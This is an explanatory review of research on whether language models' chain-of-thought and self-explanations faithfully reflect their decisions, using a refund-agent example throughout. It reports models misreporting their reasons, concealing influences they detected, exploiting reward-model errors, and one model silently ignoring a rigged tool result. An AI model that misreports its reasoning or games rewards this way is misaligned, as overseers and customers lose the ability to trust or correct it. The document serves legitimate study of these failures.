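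Calling the reasoning "incomplete" is not much of a defence to the customer with the kettle. The team lead's comment was the one thing that turned an approval into a refusal, so it was what the customer most needed the reasoning to mention. Barez and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Zaman and Srivastava, arguing that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't answer the objection that planted cues may be a poor way to measure how unfaithful the reasoning is.

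### Editing a step

Researchers can also test reasoning without planting anything in the question, by changing a step and checking whether the next one follows from it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, did this at Brown University with sums of two three-digit numbers. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and put its reasoning into a standard form:

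111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

If researchers change the second 511 to 611, a model that calculates from the written numbers should continue with 641. If it writes 541, it got the number some other way.

Across 256 sums and five kinds of step, the model's next number was consistent with the edit 39.3% of the time on average. At one step, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half, the model had determined its answer independently of the reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because "541 + 5" was still in the text and the model could have added the numbers again.

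They then let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted what it did. They labelled 60 continuations by hand and had a model judge label 3,072:

| After the edit, the model | By hand | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the error and corrects it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carries the error through to a wrong total | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Adds steps that lead back to the right total | 10.0% | 15.7% |
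| Gives the right total and ignores its own steps | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the last two rows, the model seems to be justifying an answer it already had. For example, one continuation made up for a wrongly inserted 500 by subtracting 325 again. The first row is harder to interpret, because a model that corrects an error may be checking its work, or it may have found that the step didn't fit a total it had already computed.

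Because the model often detects the edit, the edit itself may change how the model works. Kang and colleagues tested this by controlling attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token counts. They recorded attention patterns from unedited runs and forced the model to use them on edited text. At the second addition, the step they examined most closely, the next number followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% without forcing. Forcing the model to use patterns from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so forcing alone didn't cause the rise. A few other steps showed similar but mostly weaker effects.

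In an ordinary run, then, the model may rely on its written steps much more than the editing test suggests, because the test introduces a mistake and the model stops relying on the steps when it detects one. Kang and colleagues conclude more generally that it may be very hard to confirm by experiment how such systems behave "in the wild". The same doubt applies to their own result, because a network with borrowed attention patterns isn't in its normal state either.

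The doubt is most serious when an edit contradicts the text around it. Suppose the shop changes "41 days have passed" to "14 days have passed" in the refund agent's reasoning, and the agent still refuses. The agent may have ignored the number, or it may have responded to the fact that 2 March to 12 April isn't 14 days. If the shop instead changes the delivery date in the order record and has the agent generate new reasoning, the edit creates no contradiction. This is a better test of what causes refusals, though it no longer tests the original reasoning.

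### The point where the answer settles

Cutting the reasoning short avoids false statements altogether. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, took reasoning from three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and proceeded as follows:

1. Cut the text after sentence i and make the model answer at once.
2. Record the answer and the model's confidence in it, pᵢ.
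3. Repeat for every sentence, and compute the change in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.
4. Mark the sentence with the largest increase as the point where the model commits to its answer.

Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model's answer settled after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, depending on the type of problem, while the answer of Google's gemma-4-26B settled after only 13% to 23%. So most of the Google model's reasoning came after its answer had settled. This later text often contained phrases of doubt and rechecking, which a reader would naturally take for hesitation.

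Before the jump, the reasoning seems to help produce the answer. The models sometimes reached high confidence in one answer and then switched to another, and different runs on the same problem tended to go through the same candidate answers.

Scalena and colleagues checked the split by changing numbers in the text by up to 5, using competition problems and gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

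| Share of numbers changed | Up to the point of commitment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers left the correct first part in place when they altered the later part, but removed everything after the first part when they altered that. Changing half the numbers in the later part also changed more than a quarter of the answers, so that part can affect the answer even if it normally doesn't. A recheck that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged too, so the stable answer doesn't prove that the rechecking was for show.

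How Scalena and colleagues selected their problems matters more for the refund agent. They dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning added little confidence. Kang and colleagues, like Barez and colleagues, expect reasoning to matter more on hard tasks, where a model can't get the answer without writing out the steps. Comparing 41 with 30 is easy, so the agent's answer may have been fixed before the first sentence of its reasoning. To find out, the shop would have to cut the text at that point.

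### Which answers go into the score

Researchers often leave out part of their data, and this can change the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, looked at the practice of scoring only reasoning that led to a correct answer. An invented example shows the effect. Experimenters edit a step in 1,000 reasoning texts and count how often the answer changes as it should:

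| Original answer | Texts | Answer changes as it should | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Wrong | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

Someone who scores only the correct answers reports 70% instead of 62%. In general, let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The gap is then

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

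Here the covariance is 0.42 − 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.048, and dividing it by 0.60 gives a gap of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The gap is zero only if being correct and responding properly to the edit are uncorrelated.

In Pan and Pan's main experiment, on 1,000 arithmetic problems with the model GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. It was positive for all four models they tested. Problems with fewer operations are easier both to solve and to recalculate after an edit, but this explains only about 43% of the gap on GLM-5.3.

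Pan and Pan also list how earlier studies selected their cases. One well-known study of shortcuts in competition mathematics used only correct answers. The study that introduced the forgetting test used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Anthropic's researchers kept only cases where the cue had changed the answer. Their test requires this, but it means that the 25% figure applies only to those cases. Results also depend on how mentions are detected. In an experiment Pan and Pan cite, two detection methods gave 74.4% and 69.7% on the same data, a difference large enough to reverse the ranking of some models.

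If a vendor claims that its model's reasoning is 80% faithful, a buyer should ask which answers the figure covers. A customer seeking a refund is most likely to want an explanation when the model's answer is wrong, and a score based only on correct answers leaves those cases out.

### When the user sees only a summary

Many products show a summary instead of the reasoning itself, and label it with a word such as "thinking". Another model may have written the summary, and it can omit parts of the reasoning, so a claim about the reasoning may not hold for the summary. If the reasoning mentions a decisive note 80% of the time, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the user will see the note mentioned in 40% of cases.

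*Why Models Know But Don't Say* indicates how much can be lost between a model's reasoning and the text users see, although it compares the reasoning with final answers, not summaries. Among cases where a cue had influenced the model, only the reasoning mentioned the cue in 55.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The answers therefore mentioned the cue in only about a third of cases. A good summary might mention it much more often, but someone would have to measure that for each product.

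A summary also prevents outsiders from running most of the tests. The shop can't edit a step of the reasoning, cut it short or replace it with dots if the provider never releases the full text. Developers discuss in their reports how informative the reasoning of current models is, but a customer who sees only a summary can't check their claims against her own case.

The difference also matters for logs, because a trace field called "reasoning" may hold either the original text or a summary. The shop has to find out which before it quotes the field to a customer. If the field for the headphones refusal mentions the 41 days but not the four earlier returns, and it holds the original text, the shop knows at least that the agent's reasoning didn't mention those returns. If it holds a summary, the reasoning may have discussed them at length.

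## Can a model correctly explain its own answer when asked?

Suppose the customer asks the refund agent, "Why did you refuse?" and the agent replies, "I refused because the policy allows refunds for 30 days, and your headphones arrived 41 days ago." Researchers call this a self-explanation. The model generates it as new text, from a context that now also includes the refusal and the customer's question.

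To explain why it refused a refund, the model can draw on the visible text, such as the policy passage and the order record. It can also use what it learned in training about why shops refuse refunds, which would be enough to write a convincing reason for almost any refusal. It may also be able to use its internal state. When a network processes a context, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the computation for later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones. Much of the computation behind the refusal is therefore still available when the model explains it, provided that the same model has the same context. This no longer holds if the software has dropped an old tool result from the conversation or the shop has switched to a newer model, but the customer won't notice because the explanation will read just as well.

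Even if a model has access to information about how it produced an answer, it may not use that information when explaining the answer. A reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether it did, because a different model given the same conversation would probably give the same reason.

### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. An agent that really refused because of the elapsed time should approve the same request on day 12. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

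1. A model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, usually a real record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, gets the first question, the answer to it and the new question, and predicts the first model's new answer.
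4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The results are averages over the five models that served as predictors.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

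NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of the agent's 100 refund decisions right without its explanations and 79 right with them (invented numbers). The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes the comparison fairer to models whose answers are easy to predict without explanations. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

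All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |

This is evidence that self-explanations carry information about how a model decides, but it is modest, because the predictors were still wrong almost a fifth of the time with the best explanations. A small open model scored highest, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, so a shop can't assume that a more capable agent will explain itself better.

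For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanations with the chain of thought. The explanations helped the predictors more, although they averaged 135 words and the chain of thought averaged 722. They may have helped more because the prompt asked for the important factors only in the explanation.

### When another model writes the explanation

The gain could have come from the predictors expecting fewer changes in the first model's answer. Without explanations, they expected too many. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Perhaps any sensible argument for the first answer would have had that effect.

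Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. So another model, given the question and the answer, could have written most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction.

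One example shows where the rest can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Claude to a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted these answers correctly when given the model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

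Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The models' advantage remained when the researchers turned reasoning off, at 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, so written reasoning does not account for all of it. But there may be a simpler explanation than introspection, because the same training shapes a model's explanations and its later answers. If GPT-5.2 generally gives weight to time at the company, it will tend to mention that factor and use it in later decisions, even if it retains nothing about how it reached a particular answer.

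### Explanations that mislead

GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the four men. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

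Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong when they have it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate among the ten models they list. The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require the explanation to have caused the errors, and some of these predictions would have been wrong without it.

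Chance variation in the models' own answers also accounts for some of the failures, since each model answered each question only once. To estimate how much, the researchers drew repeated answers from two models and calculated the score of a predictor that always names the most common answer. It would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

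On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This is mildly reassuring for a shop that suspects its agent of treating groups differently and wants to know whether its explanations hide the influence of sex or race. But the result is an average, and individual explanations can still mislead. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5's prediction changed when race and marital status were changed, but its explanation mentioned neither.

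The moral dilemmas had by far the lowest average score, 6.0%, against 42.8% for diabetes. All the Gemma models scored below zero on the dilemmas, meaning their explanations made predictions worse. On questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 2.9% and 9.4%. In these tests, self-explanations were least informative on the kinds of question where people may most want an honest explanation.

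### From yes-or-no questions to ordinary answers

The refund agent's decision resembles the questions in this test, because the agent either approves or refuses and the order record has fields such as the delivery date and the number of earlier returns. The shop could run the test itself by collecting pairs of past requests that differ in one or two fields and checking whether the agent's explanation of one decision helps to predict the other.

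The models in the study gave the answer and the explanation in a single response, in random order, so some explanations came first and could influence the answer. The customer asks after getting the answer, perhaps a day later. The test also measures how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, which isn't quite the same as whether it gives their cause. If customers with many earlier returns also tend to ask late, "too many days have passed" will predict refusals well even if the notes about returns cause the refusals. Changing only the delivery date, as in the counterfactual test, avoids this problem.

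Mayne and colleagues regard extending this to free-form answers as an open problem. If an agent summarises a contract and says it left out a clause because the clause was routine, there is no yes-or-no answer to predict. The shop could pick one property, such as whether the summary of a similar contract mentions termination, and score explanations on that, but the result would apply only to that property. So the 11% to 37% can't be used as a measure of how well chatbots explain their ordinary answers.

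### Can a model observe its own workings?

People know whether they are hungry without having to observe their own eating. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that if a model has such access, its reports may contain information that an outside observer couldn't infer.

Binder and colleagues published the best-known evidence in favour. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that it may have done so by simulating its answer and reporting the result. Such a model could correctly tell the customer that it would refuse her again without being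 able to explain why.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is closer to her question. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for each feature, and the models could then report those weights accurately. This shows that a model can describe how it weighs features, at least after such training. But the researchers note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge of their habits. If the refund agent did the same, it would describe how it usually decides, which may not be how it decided to refuse this refund.

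Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their knowledge of language. They compared each model's answers about sentences, such as whether one was grammatical, with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of models as 21, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that they were smaller ones. Song and colleagues also re-examined a report that a model could infer its own temperature setting from a sentence it had just written. Another model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the setting just as well.

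A customer might ask the agent whether it took the 30 days from the policy or from memory. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested something similar. They measured how strongly learned facts competed internally with false statements in the context in two models, sorted the results into three levels, and had the models predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the strength of the learned fact correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It scored 50% and 57%, so the models' results don't show that they had information about their own internal workings.

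### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic used a test that a model can't pass by reading the prompt. He recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference represents the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added this difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly.

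Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best strength and place in the network. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey didn't mention injections and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

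In another experiment, he forced the model's reply to be an out-of-place word, "bread", and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model tended to say it had intended the word. This experiment is the most like the customer's question, because the model has to account for something it has already written. The result suggests that the model's explanation depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. It also shows that such an explanation can be wrong, since the model said it had intended a word it hadn't chosen.

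Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that models may make up the colourful details in their reports. Singh and colleagues doubt even the successes, because a model could answer correctly by detecting that something was odd, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. To separate the two, they added trials in which they left the model's activations unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

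The replication used open models because the same Claude model couldn't be tested. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and to a large extent Gemma 3 27B, reproduced the original pattern: they detected some of the injections and gave very few false alarms. Qwen2.5 72B didn't. But Llama and Qwen3 also often reported the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama did about as well as chance, Qwen3 mostly chose "neither", and Gemma failed as well.

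So a report of an injected thought may only mean that the model detected something unusual. That doesn't fully explain the trials in which Claude named the right concept, but Lederman and Mahowald argue from their own experiments that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Conversely, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* cites work suggesting that models may register an injection in the scores they give to possible answers while denying it in writing.

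Whichever side is right about these experiments, they do little to answer the customer's question, because noticing a strong, artificial signal is much easier than identifying which of several ordinary influences decided a refusal. The dispute was still open in October 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report internal signals, takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training.

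### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't reliably report what influenced them, developers could reward them for doing so. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. This suggests that the model starts with some useful self-knowledge.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to explain their answers faithfully. They added a random word or an opinion to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, they changed "Jordan stayed late" to "Jordan secretly stayed late", or added "My teacher believes the answer is A." The model then explained its answer, and they rewarded it if the explanation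 mentioned an addition that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't.

The score is the correlation, over the whole dataset, between whether the addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model can't raise its score by mentioning every addition or none. Before training, the scores were near zero. After training, they were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words. On opinions, they were 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If half of the additions changed the answer and half of the explanations mentioned them, a score of 0.664 would mean that 83% of the explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the addition.

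The skill carried over to new sets of questions, with scores of up to 0.691, but hardly at all to a new kind of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions, which by the same arithmetic means it was right 59% of the time, little better than chance. Training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer either way. If a shop trained its agent to admit when a customer's opinion had swayed it, the shop would have little reason to expect the agent to be honest about the influence of a note in the order record.

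Even the good scores need caution. Cheah and colleagues used the models' answers from before training to work out which additions mattered, but the trained models may have answered differently. They warn that this may explain some of the improvement. They also report the same two scores on opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, for a different exercise, which trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. That would be a strange coincidence, so one pair may be a mistake.

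The yes-or-no exercise showed that models which had learned to detect an influence still didn't disclose it, and often wrote that the word hadn't affected their decision. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the information. Rewarding disclosure reduced the gap between detection and disclosure but also made the explanations shorter, apparently because a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention the wrong thing.

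### Useful even if unfaithful?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the same month with no experiments, proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions and act on them. It recommends using self-explanations to put technical findings into plain language, to give people arguments to weigh, and to present several points of view. A doctor, for instance, would get the evidence for and against each diagnosis and make the decision herself.

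Critics argue, in part, that self-explanations are probably unfaithful because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. That claim is too sweeping, since Lindsey's experiments found some access, though it was rare and limited. Their criticism of existing tests is stronger, because a model's answers vary from run to run and even a missing comma can change them. Researchers can account for much of this variation by repeating runs and using harmless edits as controls.

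Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat self-explanations as arguments, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. This is in tension with their claims that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness, because an argument can be good whatever caused the model to produce it.

Both views can be right, because people use explanations for different purposes. If the explanation states the date on file, a customer whose delivery slip shows a later date can contest the refusal, regardless of what drove the agent's decision.

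But suppose she accepts the refusal and decides to return her next purchase within 20 days. If the note about her earlier returns caused the refusal, the agent may refuse her again, and the explanation will have cost her money. An engineer who rewrites the date rule in response to the same explanation will also fix the wrong thing. Herrewijnen and colleagues list auditing and debugging among the uses of self-explanations, and both require faithfulness. Asking users whether an explanation helped wouldn't reveal the problem, particularly since people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

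The shop could therefore have its agent answer "Why did you refuse?" with the rule, the delivery date and a way to correct the date, without saying "I refused because". Before letting the agent promise that a return within 30 days will succeed, the shop should run a counterfactual test with a later delivery date and the note still in place.

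## Can the reason be read from inside the model?

The refund agent may misreport why it refused, but a computation still produced the refusal. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in that computation mean. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which can look inside its Claude models in ways its customers can't.

### From activations to features

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer reads the token's activations, the numbers that represent it inside the model, and adds to them. After the last layer, the model turns the result into scores for possible next tokens. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) typically serves several unrelated purposes, probably in part because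 models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that gets around this by learning a large dictionary of patterns. It rewrites a list of activations h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength. Training favours a sum that is close to h and uses few features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A person or another model then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label.

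Suppose an engineer looks at the word "can't" in the refusal and finds two active features, labelled "time limits" and "returned goods". If the labels are right, the model represents both concepts at that point. She still doesn't know which of them led to the refusal, because an active feature, like a passage in a trace, may have had no effect on the answer. She could also miss an influence because the dictionary has no feature for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these gaps are hard to predict.

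### One attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph adds causal links between features. Lindsey and colleagues made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, they did the following:

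1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduce this method.
2. They ran the substitute on the prompt. It used the original model's attention patterns unchanged. They also added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute and the real model. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
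3. They computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the resulting graph, the features are points and the contributions are arrows.
4. They removed everything that contributed little, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

The simplified graph had an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both led to "say Austin". But there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

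The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

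The Sacramento result is the most convincing because it confirmed a prediction about the real model's output that could easily have failed. The changes in other features are weaker evidence, since the way the researchers intervened guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. They also consider the effect on the output the most important check.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The quarter is an informal estimate based on prompts the researchers chose, so it isn't a success rate for refund decisions. A refusal based on pages of instructions, orders and policies is probably harder to trace than the end of a nine-word sentence. Each graph also covers only one token,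 so the engineer would have to choose which word of the refusal to explain.

The graphs don't explain attention. In the trigonometry problem from the same study, where Claude worked backwards from a hint, the graph showed how the hinted answer of 4 became the made-up value of 0.8. It couldn't show why the model used the hint at all, because the substitute takes the attention patterns as given. For the refund agent, the missing part could matter most. A graph might show how the delivery date led to "can't" without showing why the model attended to the date and not to the note about earlier returns.

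An intervention can also make a minor cause look like the main one. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One error was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for reward-model errors contributed weakly, and features for ordinary cooking contributed more. But pushing the weak features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". So if the shop suppressed a "returned goods" feature and the refusal disappeared, it could say that the feature mattered but not that it was the main reason.

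### Tools that describe activations in words

Reading graphs takes practice, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations. An activation oracle takes activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Does the model represent this customer as dishonest?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. An oracle asked whether the earlier returns mattered can build a plausible answer from the suggestion in the question.

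A natural-language autoencoder works without a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Anthropic explains that nobody can check the text directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

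FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. A high score doesn't make every statement in the verbalizer's text true. For example, the verbalizer might claim that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. They couldn't do the same for claims about how the model had reached its answer.

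These descriptions are better suited to suggesting what to test. In one trial, researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 while reading the question and relied on that number instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. A shop would want to know if its agent disregarded results from the order system in the same way.

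The method takes a lot of computation because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the method to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Concepts that a model is ready to name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, claims that models can report a small set of their internal representations, activate them on request and use them to reason through several steps, while most other processing runs automatically. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

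The researchers found these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer, h_ℓ, affects the final activations, h_final, at the same token and all later ones. The researchers average this effect over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. These tokens don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, and Claude answered 8.

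A concept could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so the researchers swapped patterns and checked what changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that Claude answered 6 after they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". When they replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, all four answers changed to match China. This is good evidence that the model uses the same internal concept to answer different questions.

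Other tests showed that much of Claude's processing happens outside this set of patterns. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. Performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and could judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in passages about as well as before.

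The lens might therefore never show a cause of the refund agent's decision. Choosing between approval and refusal may resemble a multiple-choice question more than a chain of reasoning. The lens also covers only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, so it could show "return" but not "four earlier returns". According to Anthropic, these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *J-Space*, a post by an outside author on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which at least shows that the lens can be tried outside Anthropic.

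### Explaining odd answers from real conversations

Most of these results come from cases that the researchers picked. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether the tools help to explain ordinary odd behaviour, and for that they needed many cases with known causes. They built a system called CHIVE, which runs counterfactual tests automatically:

1. A target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
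2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An agent edits the prompt, has the target model answer it another 30 times and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A model judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30. Here are its other experiments:

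| Version of the prompt | Range misstated |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added that explains what max and min do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
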